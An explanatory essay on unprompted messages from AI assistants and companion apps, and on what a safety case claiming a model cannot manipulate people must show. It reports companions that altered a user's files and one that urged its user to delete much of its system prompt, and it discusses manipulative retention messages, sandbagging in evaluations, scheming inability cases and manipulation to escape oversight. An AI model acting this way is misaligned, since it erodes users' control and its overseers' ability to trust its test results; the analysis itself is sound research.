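# Unprompted messages from AI assistants and companion apps, and what they mean for claims that a model cannot manipulate people

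## What are outbound messages, and what is a claim that a model cannot manipulate?

AI assistants and AI companions are programs that hold conversations using a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. An assistant helps with tasks and information, while a companion plays a friend, a partner or a character, and people use it mainly for the relationship. With both, a person usually writes and the model answers, but some products now also send the first message.

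Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday evening about a quarrel with her sister, then closes it. If the chatbot only replies to messages, nothing more happens until she opens it again. But if the same model runs in an app whose code sends a message after two days of silence, a notification appears on her phone on Wednesday evening: "I keep thinking about what you told me. Are you two talking again?" With the second app, she no longer decides alone when the conversation is over.

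The Wednesday notification is an outbound message, meaning one that reaches users when they haven't just written to the system. Researchers more often say "proactive", but Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that the word covers both simple reminders and systems that anticipate what a person wants and act on it. For questions about influence, it is more useful to ask who chose the occasion for the message.

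### Who chose the occasion

Sometimes the user requests an outbound message. A scheduled task is an instruction, usually set by the user, that makes the system run and report at a chosen time, such as a reminder to take a tablet at nine or a summary of the news every morning. The model may still write the words, which leaves some room for influence, but a user who asked for the interruption can judge it by whether it was useful.

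In other products, the company's code determines when to send a message. The two-day rule in the example is a silence threshold, which triggers a message to anyone who has been away that long. The user did not ask for this rule and may not know it exists.

The third possibility is that the model chooses whether to send a message. This is usually done with a heartbeat, a timer that runs the model at intervals and lets it decide whether to do anything. ("Decide" here means only that the model's output, rather than a fixed rule, determines what happens.) *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects and finds a common pattern in which code creates the occasion to act and the model determines the result. Some cases are mixed. One companion add-on in the sample runs the model after a set period of silence and lets it decide whether to send anything.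 The developer sets the threshold, but the message is best counted as the model's because the model could have sent nothing.

Users can distinguish a programmed wake-up from what the companion does next. Feng and Xiao's team also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One had set a timer to wake hers, and after one wake-up it looked up the website of a school she had once mentioned regretting not attending. She said the waking was programmed, but what the companion did next "was something he decided at that moment". The ten interviewees were enthusiasts, nine of whom described their agents as romantic partners, so they don't represent ordinary users. But her interview shows that a user can know that a timer woke the companion and still find what it did meaningful.

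The reason given for a message is separate from who chose its timing. A check-in message is an outbound message whose stated reason is the relationship or the user's absence, not a task. Feng and colleagues found that the assistants in their sample had to justify contact by its usefulness, while the companions could make contact without a task. They point out that this changes what it means to refuse. A person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message was never meant to help, and turning it down may feel like rebuffing someone. Research on assistants can miss this kind of contact. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, covers contact that begins when no user request is active, but it ties that contact to deadlines, status changes and similar events in the user's existing affairs.

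A check called the send gate determines whether a proposed message goes out, no matter who chose the occasion for it. The gate can be written in program code, which the model cannot overrule, or in a prompt, which works only as long as the model follows it.

Messages may lead to re-engagement, which is a user's return to conversation after an absence. They may also lead to sustained influence, which is an effect on a person's beliefs, feelings or actions that builds up over several conversations. Re-engagement can happen without sustained influence. For example, the woman might open the app on Wednesday, type "yes, all fine" and go to bed.

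### Manipulation and persuasion

A message can bring somebody back without doing anything wrong, as a dentist's reminder does. The worry is manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving good reasons. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the person can weigh and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes nearly the same distinction. It says rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation circumvents or degrades the capacity to reason. Coercion differs from both because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

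Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why the obvious candidates fail. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits deception well, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call nagging manipulative. Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery also have trouble with nagging. Accounts that treat it as pressure cover nagging and emotional blackmail but leave out plain misdirection. The definition used above is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, which covers both deception and the exploitation of weakness. It does not explain what the two have in common, but it includes nagging, which matters here because a chatbot that can only answer cannot nag someone who has closed it.

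The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter from a Cambridge University Press book, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. The Wednesday message shows the difficulty. If it had read "I've been so lonely since you left", it would have reported a feeling that the company has no grounds to report, and played on guilt. That would be manipulative on nearly every account. "Are you two talking again?" is harder to judge, because a good friend might ask it. The philosopher Michael Klenk holds that a person manipulates by using a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the target. By that test, the friendly question is also manipulative if the company chose it because questions about family bring the most people back,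 even though it contains no falsehood about the sister or anything else she is deciding.

A developer who says that a model cannot manipulate people has to say what "manipulate" includes, because definitions differ. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, count bribes, threats and even rational persuasion as manipulation when an AI system uses them to steer people towards its own harmful ends. Akbulut and colleagues exclude rational persuasion, so two companies could make the same claim and mean quite different things by it.

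Akbulut's team also distinguish process harm, the wrong done by trying to bypass someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which requires that the attempt change what the person believes or does in a way that harms them. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed. "Cannot manipulate" is naturally a claim about success, so it would be true of a model that constantly tried and always failed. Good behaviour would not make the claim true if the model could succeed when it tried.

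### Safety cases and inability claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The method comes from industries where failures kill people, and Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a traditional definition on which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so the argument has to cover the setting as well as the system. They also criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as a justification written shortly before release, whereas safety engineers maintain theirs from the first design until the system is retired. The criticism is relevant to chat products, because a model can pass its tests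 and an update can later add a timer that triggers unprompted messages.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments used in a safety case into four families. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it tried. A control argument is that it could not cause the harm given the measures that restrain it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it would not cause the harm although it could. A deference argument relies on assurances from AI advisers that have earned trust. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase the inability claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

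If a company argues that its companion is harmless because the send gate blocks messages that play on guilt, it is making a control argument, which depends on how well the gate works. If it argues that the model has learned not to write such messages, it is appealing to trustworthiness. An inability argument is the simplest of the three and in one respect the most demanding, since it has to hold even with the gate removed and the model trying as hard as it can to manipulate people.

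Dassanayake and colleagues adapted this scheme to manipulation. They were concerned with an AI system, deployed inside the company that built it, that manipulates employees to escape oversight. A companion app is a different setting with different victims, but the same logic applies. They describe two ways to support an inability claim.

The direct form relies on the model failing realistic tests of manipulation. Evaluators build situations that resemble the deployment, give the model every incentive to manipulate, and measure how often it succeeds. The tests need human participants, and results from a human manipulator for comparison. Because developers train models to refuse to manipulate, evaluators must first undo the refusals, for example by using a version without that training or by training the model further to manipulate. They must also rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately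 underperforms in a test. This is awkward because a model that hides its ability to manipulate is already manipulating its evaluators. The claim stands if the success rate stays below a preset limit across a wide enough range of people and situations.

The indirect form of the argument is that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three such skills: situational awareness (a system's grasp of what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel). Evaluators test each skill with its own benchmark, which is far easier than staging manipulation attempts on real people. But this argument assumes that manipulation is impossible without the missing skill. Dassanayake and colleagues rate this form as the weaker one and give the example of a model that reads people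 well but plans badly, which might still manipulate them in a short exchange.

Google DeepMind has published an indirect argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) disputes the premise that these skills are necessary. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth, because the company had access to a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed. An indirect argument about manipulation faces the same kind of counterexample. A model may need very little planning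 to make a lonely person feel guilty for staying away if a timer keeps prompting it to send messages.

### Why the claim is about a product

Barrett and colleagues' second objection bears more closely on outbound messages. They wrote that an inability claim "is about what the deployed system could do", but DeepMind had tested the language model by itself. The deployed system also had memory, tools and software to assemble its instructions, and these could supply some of the awareness that the model alone lacked, a little more with each session.

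Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the point as a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, and M is the model. S is the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and anything else the developer adds around the model. C is the context, which includes who the users are, what they use the system for and who oversees it. Because S and C can vary, knowing M is not enough to determine B. The paper's example is two versions of a medical system that use the same model, so no test of the model alone could tell them apart. When asked about a drug interaction, one version answers immediately, while the other withholds its recommendation until it has the patient's history, medications and allergies.

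For these products, S is the deployment configuration, meaning the product features around a model, such as memory, tools, timers and notification rights. The chatbot that only answers and the app that writes on Wednesday have the same M but a different S. An experiment in which a participant chats with a model once tests only the chatbot.

Measurements confirm that the software around a model affects its behavior. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared safety scores for bare models with scores for the same models inside agent software, known as scaffolds. Changing only the format of otherwise identical questions moved the scores by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and one of three scaffolds, which splits a task into pieces and merges the results, lowered them by 7.3 points. Developers also can't rely on one correction for every model. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave models a prompt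 designed to help users check their answers, one model's score for providing that help rose to the maximum and another's did not change. Neither study tested a system that writes first, so they don't show whether a heartbeat or a silence threshold has an effect, or how large it would be.

A company would not avoid the problem by claiming inability in every realistic setting, as Clymer and colleagues define it, because an app that messages its users is a realistic setting. The phrase "absent any safeguards" doesn't exclude such an app either. It requires the evaluator to remove whatever restrains the model, whereas a timer, a memory and permission to send notifications let the model do more.

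What must a developer show before claiming that a deployed model cannot manipulate people, when the system around it can message them again after they leave?

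## How does a system decide to contact a user?

An outbound message usually takes six steps. A trigger starts the process, the software assembles a context for the model, and the model drafts a message or outputs nothing. A send gate passes or blocks the draft, a channel such as a phone notification delivers it, and the system may then record how the user responded.

Companies mostly keep the code for these decisions private, so the most detailed account comes from Feng and colleagues' study of open-source projects. They collected companion projects through social media and ran eight searches on GitHub. They judged 93 eligible and chose twelve contrasting ones: four companions, four assistants, one system meant to be both and three add-on components. For each project, they traced memory, identity, contact, background activity and outside actions to specific lines of code or prompt.

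They did not run any of the software, so their findings describe what one version of each system is set up to do. The findings don't show how often a model follows its prompt or how users react. They picked the projects for variety, so the proportions in the sample can't be used to estimate those in the market.

### The occasion

The simplest trigger is a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a documentation page for one of the four assistants, describes a "Proactive check" that setup creates and turns on. It runs every 30 minutes by default and can send the owner a direct message. Leon, another of the assistants, has a similar timer called the pulse. Its developer, Grenard (2026), explains in *Road to 2.0* that Leon regularly goes through its pending tasks and the reflections in its private diary, then determines whether to do something useful. The reason for contacting a user can therefore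 come from text the model wrote earlier.

Other systems respond to events or to the user's silence, as the companion add-on dylan-heartbeat does. A changed file or a signal from another web service can also trigger Psycheros, a companion. GAIA, an assistant, acts on reminders and tracked tasks. Its instructions exclude intentions the user only mentions, so "I should ring my sister" would not by itself lead to a reminder.

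In all of these systems the model can wake and send nothing. Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, describes a framework that can remove this option. A "dialogue pacemaker" wakes the model periodically, but a model that chose silence every time would leave the conversation stalled for good. Yang therefore adds an optional limit on silence, which takes effect when this condition is true:

g(t) = z ∧ (b exists) ∧ (t ≥ b) ∧ allow(t)

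Here t is the current time, z records whether the user has switched the rule on, and b is the deadline for the next contact. The term allow(t) means that outside rules, such as quiet hours and frequency limits, permit contact at that time. When all four parts hold, the code rejects any plan that contains no message. The model still chooses the words, but its tendency to stay silent no longer protects the user, even if it looked reliable in testing.

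### The context and the draft

When software wakes a model, the model has only the information in its prompt, and systems can describe the same absence very differently. The companion pulse supplies the time since the user last wrote, so that the model does not answer a days-old message as if it had just arrived. In dylan-heartbeat, the model gets the chat history, and the built-in prompt attaches no emotional meaning to the gap. The prompt in Miru, a companion app, presents silence as possible restraint and a long absence as possible coldness. Miru's code also keeps numbers for the character's mood and the user's estimated mood, and changes them as the absence grows. Miru's prompt instructs the model to keep contact light and not demand a reply. Still, suggesting that the user may have gone cold gives the model more material for an emotional appeal than stating only the length of the absence.

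The decision also depends on what the system remembers about the user. GAIA's instructions allow only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, whereas Miru also stores impressions that the model formed during conversation. A message from Miru may therefore be based on a guess that the user never confirmed, and the user could not tell this from the message.

Memory can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) report on Lita, a companion they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was designed to merge repeated observations and give the model the best-confirmed ones. But the merging code split text at spaces, which the Japanese entries did not contain, so it never found a match. Lita wrote fluently throughout, but the model was receiving the oldest surviving notes about its own character instead of the best-confirmed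 ones. The store of observations about users discarded 73.6% of its entries, and the share lost was largest for the people who talked to Lita most.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern in which the model produces a stream of candidate thoughts and then rates its motivation to express them. Lita follows this pattern to draft its messages. Every three minutes, Lita's software picked a starting point for each user (the recent conversation, an old memory or one of Lita's own supposed concerns) and had the model write a thought.

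Messages drafted long in advance become outdated. In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview, the system prepares a good-luck message for the next morning, and the user then says the interview has been cancelled. A fixed timer would send the message anyway. Yang's framework checks every prepared message against the latest conversation before delivery. For follow-ups hours or days away, it stores only a time to reconsider and waits until then to write any message.

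The available tests suggest that models often act when they have nothing useful to add. In *ProEvent*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) had models read simulated chats and update a user's timetable when the chats called for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 made changes at 96.5% of the points where none was needed, and missed 21.9% of the points where one was. Needless changes fell to 40.8% when the model had to reason first about whether any action was necessary. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) found that voice agents also often spoke up when nothing in the conversation called for it. Editing a timetable is very different from writing to a lonely person, and the models in *ProEvent* are about a year old, so the percentages may not apply to companion apps or newer models. Still, the results suggest that a system needs some limit on unprompted messages besides the model's own restraint.

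### The send gate

The table compares six of the systems whose code Feng and colleagues read.

| System | What justifies a message | What has the last word | What a "no" does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miru (companion) | A long silence or an unanswered message | Code, which checks for recent user activity, among other things | Enters the record of the relationship |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | Company, such as an invitation to a mini-game | Code, which pauses contact after a goodbye | Lengthens the wait before the next game invitation |
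| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | Silence beyond a threshold | The model, with sending as the default | No separate rule reported; the model rereads the chat history |
| Sentient (assistant) | A suggestion that a model rates as worth the interruption | Code, which applies score thresholds and quiet hours | No separate rule reported; preference scores affect later suggestions |
| GAIA (assistant) | An explicit reminder or tracked task | Code checks the task's status, but only a prompt tells a mistaken run to stop quietly | A prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer |
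| Leon (assistant) | Something useful found in memory or context | Code, which skips recent conversations and applies waiting periods | A model classifies the reply, then code suppresses similar suggestions |

Whether code or a prompt controls contact does not depend on whether the system is a companion or an assistant. Miru has a firmer gate than GAIA, although its reasons for making contact are more emotional. The weakest gate in the table is in dylan-heartbeat, where the model must output an explicit no-action marker to avoid sending a message. Any other text normally goes to the user's phone without review, so even muddled output can be sent.

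An unwanted message therefore has a different cause depending on the system, although the user sees the same notification in each case. In Miru or Sentient, the developer's checks missed a situation. In GAIA, the model ignored an instruction. In dylan-heartbeat, there may be no fault.

Most measurements of how well models follow written rules come from programming, where projects give coding agents a file of policies. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark, found that coding agents followed between 51.8% and 63.8% of the policies that applied to their work. In one setting the agents had to look up the policies themselves, which a companion with the rule already in its prompt does not have to do. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation with higher figures, about 80% to 86% for individual policies. In its own experiment, agents followed conditional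 rules less often than rules worded as plain prescriptions or explanations. This matters for a send gate because rules about contact are nearly always conditional, such as a rule to stay silent if the user has said goodbye.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls a rule of this kind a "Pretty Please" request and advises developers to use hard mechanisms wherever the rule permits one. Many contact rules do, because code can read a clock, count the messages sent this week and check whether the user has switched notifications off. Code cannot so easily detect whether a sentence plays on guilt. The paper lists sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, among the fuzzy policies that only probabilistic methods can enforce, and manipulation surely belongs there too. Code can limit how many chances a model has to manipulate someone, but judging the content of each message will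 usually take another model, which can be wrong.

Code can also change. When OpenClaw moved its old heartbeats to a new job system, it removed a check that had suppressed duplicate messages. A one-time note warned owners that "repeated updates can be delivered". Anyone who had assessed the earlier version would have had to assess the new one.

### A prompted gate in use

Lita is the only system here with figures from actual use. A second call to a language model, which Ikeda and Ishikawa call a brake, decided whether Lita could send a message. The brake's prompt listed three acceptable reasons to speak: a clearly new topic, a specific reference to a past episode, or a first approach after at least ten minutes of silence. It also listed five reasons to stop, including a conversation that had just closed, three or more unanswered messages, and a theme already present in Lita's last five messages.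 The last line of the prompt's guidance was "when in doubt, false". The software separately required at least five minutes between messages.

During the deployment, the system generated and evaluated 57,038 candidate thoughts and sent 441 of them, less than 1%, as unprompted messages. The rule against repeated themes alone fired in 62.6% of evaluations, yet two participants still complained that Lita kept raising the same topics, and one said this made replying feel like a chore.

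The conversation log contains 428 of the 441 messages. Failed sends or gaps in logging account for the other 13. Participants replied within an hour to 96 of the logged messages (22.4%), compared with 72.6% of Lita's ordinary replies.

Lita ran as an app inside Slack, a workplace chat program, so its messages arrived as Slack messages rather than as push notifications from a dedicated companion app or remarks confined to a chat window the user already had open. The paper does not report participants' notification settings, so a message may have triggered a phone notification or sat unread among messages from colleagues. Participants knew that Lita might write after roughly three minutes of silence, and one of its three starting points was to continue the recent conversation, so some of the 96 replies probably came from people who had only just stopped chatting. The 22.4% is therefore a poor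 guide to how often a message would bring back someone who had been away for two days.

### What becomes of a refusal

Users can refuse contact by saying so or by not answering. Under Lita's brake, three unanswered messages were a reason to stop. Miru's prompt treats an unanswered message as a reason to send another light greeting, so a user who ignores Miru in the hope of being left alone may get another message.

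The systems also handle an explicit "no" differently. In N.E.K.O, declining a mini-game only delays the next invitation and does not delay other kinds of contact. Leon can turn a refusal into a lasting restriction, but only if a model recognises the reply as a refusal, and "maybe later" could be read either way. In GAIA, the refusal holds as long as the model follows the instruction not to repeat the offer.

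Miru's method raises the most doubt about claims that a model cannot manipulate people. Miru adds the user's responses to earlier contact to its records of the relationship, then uses those records in later prompts. A reply such as "Please stop writing to me" could therefore inform how Miru next approaches that user. Feng and colleagues found no code that shows these records to the user. They read the code without running it, so they have no evidence that using the records makes Miru's messages more persuasive.

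Even a system that recognises a request for distance has to decide how long to honour it. In the dialogue Yang uses to demonstrate the framework, the user whose interview was cancelled asks for space. The pacemaker fires that evening and the system stays silent, but when it fires again two days later, the system sends a check-in. Yang presents this as considerate, and it may well be, but the user never said that two days was enough.

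### Two days of silence, traced twice

Suppose the woman who told a chatbot about her sister ended the conversation at eight on Monday evening by writing, "I need a week to myself, please don't write." Two hypothetical apps run the model after 48 hours of silence and every half-hour after that.

In the first app, code decides whether a message can be sent. On Monday a model classifies her sentence as a refusal, and the code stores eight o'clock the following Monday as the earliest time for contact. At eight on Wednesday her silence reaches the threshold, and the model receives the chat history and the time since her last message. It drafts "I keep thinking about what you told me. Are you two talking again?" The code compares the current time with the stored one and discards the draft. Whatever the model writes, the code also discards it at half past eight and at every later check until the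 week is up.

The second app stores no date. Its prompt contains the line "If the user has asked for space, stay silent", and its code sends any output except the no-action marker. On Wednesday at eight the model has her request and the rule in front of it, and most likely outputs the marker. Then the timer wakes it again. Between Wednesday evening and the following Monday evening there are 240 checks, and the model has to get every one of them right. If it slipped once in a hundred checks, and each check were independent, the chance of at least one message would be

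1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91%

At an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance would still be about 21%. Real errors would not be independent, because the context hardly changes from one half-hour to the next, so the true chance for a given error rate is probably lower. But a rule in the prompt that looks dependable in a single test can still fail over a week of wake-ups.

The code gate also has a weak point, on Monday evening, because it depends on how the model interprets her message. If she had written "I might go quiet for a bit", the model might not have classified it as a refusal, and the code would have had no date to enforce. If the remaining checks covered only quiet hours and recent activity, neither would block a message sent at eight in the evening after two days of silence. A button marked "no messages until Monday" would avoid the problem, because no model would have to interpret what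 she meant.

### What the people who built the timers believed

In the second half of their study, Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37, recruited through one social media platform, for about an hour each. Six had no programming experience before they began. Seven said they had set up scheduled wake-ups, and nine said their companions could message them first. The researchers did not verify these accounts.

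These participants knew how the mechanism worked but still saw choices in what it produced. The woman whose companion looked up the school she regretted not attending saw a choice in that web search. Her companion could also send messages, and a message that follows a wake-up has the same structure as the search. Another participant said she knew that AI has no consciousness, yet her companion "feels more like a being with a soul and consciousness". A third wanted a partner with an independent personality while accepting that it "may be simulated". Telling users that a timer triggered a message, or that the sender is a machine, may therefore do little to weaken the message's influence, at least for people as committed as these.

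Their beliefs also affected the limits they set. One participant used code to make her companion's file access read-only, but only after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another relied on an understanding that her companion would generally consult her. A third deleted much of the system prompt, her companion's standing instructions, at the companion's "strong suggestion" that they were too controlling, but kept the right to step in when it made errors. A companion's own messages can persuade a user to remove a limit on contact that exists only in a prompt she can edit.

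## What do assistants and companion apps send?

People who build their own companions can read the timer and the prompt behind each message, but users of a commercial product have only the message, a settings menu and whatever the company has published. The published pages usually make clear who decides what triggers a message and whether the feature starts without the user asking for it. They are less clear about how much of the scheduling the model does itself.

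### Tasks that users set

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run scheduled tasks, which users can create by asking in conversation. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, gives the example "Let me know when my package is delivered." A ChatGPT task can run at a set time, or watch for a relevant change and notify the user when it happens. On most paid plans it can also respond to an event in a connected app, such as a new email in Gmail. Users choose whether notifications arrive on their phone, by email or both.

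A free ChatGPT account can have three active tasks at once, each running no more than once a day, while a Pro account can have fifteen, running as often as every hour. Event-triggered tasks can run up to 720 times a day across an account. These limits cap how often the model runs, and a run can end without a message. With a monitoring task, the user leaves ChatGPT to judge which changes are relevant, and how often it messages them depends on that judgment.

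Google added scheduled actions to its Gemini app in June 2025. Citron (2025), a product director for the app, suggested uses such as a morning summary of unread emails or five blog ideas every Monday. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out Scheduled Actions on Android*, Gemini confirms a requested action and switches it on automatically, and a card in the chat shows a Pause button. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer jobs, can also start work when a certain email arrives or when something happens in a topic the user follows. Users can have up to 50 active schedules in Spark, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. They can edit a timed schedule by hand but have to ask Gemini to change the trigger on an email or topic monitor.

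Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes a scheduler with an extra review step. The user describes the job, Claude proposes a name, a schedule and instructions, and the user reviews them and clicks "Schedule". The feature is for paying subscribers, and the examples are mostly work reports and briefings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has three scheduling options. One runs on Anthropic's servers, so tasks continue when the user's computer is off.

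The extra click matters when the model misunderstands. Suppose someone remarks that they should look at their savings every Friday, and the model treats this as an instruction. Claude would propose a task, which the user could ignore. ChatGPT and Gemini confirm a task after creating it, so the user would have to notice the mistake and cancel. The help pages for all three products describe the model scheduling its own runs only at a user's request.

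Most of the companies' approval steps protect the user's accounts and other people. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists actions that Gemini should confirm first, including purchases, web forms and sending communications. ChatGPT may likewise pause a task before it sends a message or changes data in another app. The help pages describe no similar step for messages to the user, presumably because the user asked for them.

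### Contact that nobody requested

OpenAI also spent about nine months on a feature that did not wait for a request. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), the company wrote, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, argued more broadly in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that the real breakthrough would come when assistants understand people's goals and help "without waiting for you to prompt them".

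Pulse ran research overnight for Pro subscribers and showed them the results as cards in the morning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the topics came from memories of past chats, reactions to earlier cards, current news and, if the user allowed it, email and calendar. Someone who had asked about urban gardening might find research on tomato varieties. Each topic went through safety checks for harmful content. Users had to have memory turned on, and they could switch Pulse off in settings.

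OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026, explaining that proactive features are most useful when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer. Users who want to replace Pulse's cards can set up a scheduled task that asks for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails. The user, rather than the company, then decides when messages arrive, but after that single request the model still picks the subjects every day.

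Users don't always set up their own "scheduled tasks". Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's Finances feature may create a task called Weekly finances update. The help page includes the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" and instructions for pausing or deleting the task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Finances began reaching free users in the US on October 2, 2026, so this default may now apply to many more people. A weekly spending summary is fairly harmless, but any assessment of ChatGPT that assumed users create all its scheduled tasks would have relied on a false premise.

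Google's Daily Brief more closely resembles Pulse. Google describes it as "designed to work automatically" for anyone eligible, meaning adults in the US who have turned on Gemini's memory and connected their Google email and calendar. Li (2026), in *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*, reported in September that Google had dropped the requirement for a paid plan and was sending a notification every morning. Users who opt in to the personalisation get the brief and its notification by default, though they can turn off either the notification or the whole brief.

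Part of the brief lists deadlines and tasks, mostly from email, calendar and Gemini chats. Another part, "Looking ahead", suggests next steps towards the user's long-term goals. Gemini will show the source of an item on request, so a user can check a deadline against the email it came from. Advice about a long-term goal is harder to check, because the source shows only where the model found the goal, not whether the advice is good. Google also uses dismissals and ratings to adjust later briefs, so the system learns which suggestions a person acts on.

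OpenAI's newest form of contact is the most open-ended. On September 29, 2026, it introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do by itself. A month later, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the US exchange text messages with their dots, which will also text "proactively with updates that may be relevant for you". The user has to create the dot and turn texting on, but the announcement doesn't specify when a dot may write after that, how often, or whether the model picks the moment. The texts arrive in the same app as texts from friends and family, and they draw on the same memory as the dot in ChatGPT. OpenAI added texting in October without announcing a new model for the dots, so a test of the model from September would not have covered it.

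Anthropic has given a model more say over when to speak in a different setting, the shared work channel. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that takes part in a team's chat. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes how a separate classifier used to judge each channel message on its own to decide whether it was meant for Claude. It gives an example in which one engineer has a theory about a problem and another has the evidence for it, but neither message asks Claude for anything, so the classifier does nothing. Anthropic removed the classifier, and Claude now reads across the channel and either replies, starts work in a thread, passes the message to work already under way or stays silent.

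The model that writes the reply therefore also decides whether to send it. This is probably a modest risk in a work channel, because colleagues can see what Claude writes and object. In a private companion chat with the same design, only the user would see the messages.

The stated reason for all of these messages is that they are useful, and Feng and colleagues found the same in open-source assistants. Meta tested messages that were more like check-ins.

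### Project Omni

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to send unprompted follow-up messages on platforms including Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. The bots were characters that people had made with AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots without programming. The report relied on guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company whose freelancers were evaluating the messages as part of Project Omni. According to a quotation in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

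In one sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" hoped the user was having a harmonious day, wanted to "check in" about any new favourite soundtracks, and offered recommendations for the next movie night. The user sees a friendly question about music, but the document behind it lists retention as an aim. By Klenk's test for manipulation, the message looks like ordinary service if Meta kept the questions that users found helpful, and more like manipulation if it kept whichever ones got a reply.

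SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) reported that, under the guidelines, a bot could message only users who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and could follow up only once. Meta told Business Insider that the user must have started the conversation and that a bot would not write again if the user ignored its first message.

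Omni's rules are stricter than Miru's because they count an ignored message as a refusal. The 14-day window also excludes users who left long ago, so the feature could help sustain a recent habit but not revive one that lapsed months ago.

The published accounts describe the limits for a single bot, but they do not say whether someone who chats with four characters could get messages from all four. They also do not say what happens when a user politely declines to chat. A user who replies "Busy today, sorry" has not ignored the message, so the bot may be allowed to try again another day.

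A rule about content has a larger gap. Bots were to avoid controversial or emotional topics unless the user had raised them first. This would stop a character from opening with questions about a stranger's marriage. But people who confide in a chatbot have already raised emotional topics, so the rule protects them least, even though the bot knows most about what upsets them. It would allow a bot to ask the woman who described the quarrel with her sister, "Are you two talking again?"

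Human reviewers used an internal Meta tool to simulate the messages and checked that they were friendly, relevant and within the guidelines. That is a reasonable way to catch an offensive message, but it would not measure how a series of acceptable messages affects someone over several weeks.

Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. According to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*, Meta declined to tell Business Insider which parts were already public, and some were apparently still in early or internal trials. The three accounts all repeat Business Insider's reporting, so they count as one source. They show that Meta wrote rules for such messages and tested them, but not whether it released the feature or how users responded.

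### Five companion apps, tested from outside

SiliconANGLE noted that Character.AI and Replika had experimented before Meta with characters that contact users to keep them talking. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by Trinity College Dublin, provides some of the most detailed evidence on apps that people download mainly for the relationship. From a list of more than 130 apps, the researchers kept those that focus on simulated relationships and offer customisable characters, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

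One researcher followed a fixed script to sign up for each app on a factory-reset Google Pixel phone, explore it without paying, and explore it again with a subscription. To see how the apps behaved when a user was away, the team also left each one unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, then reopened it and sent a message.

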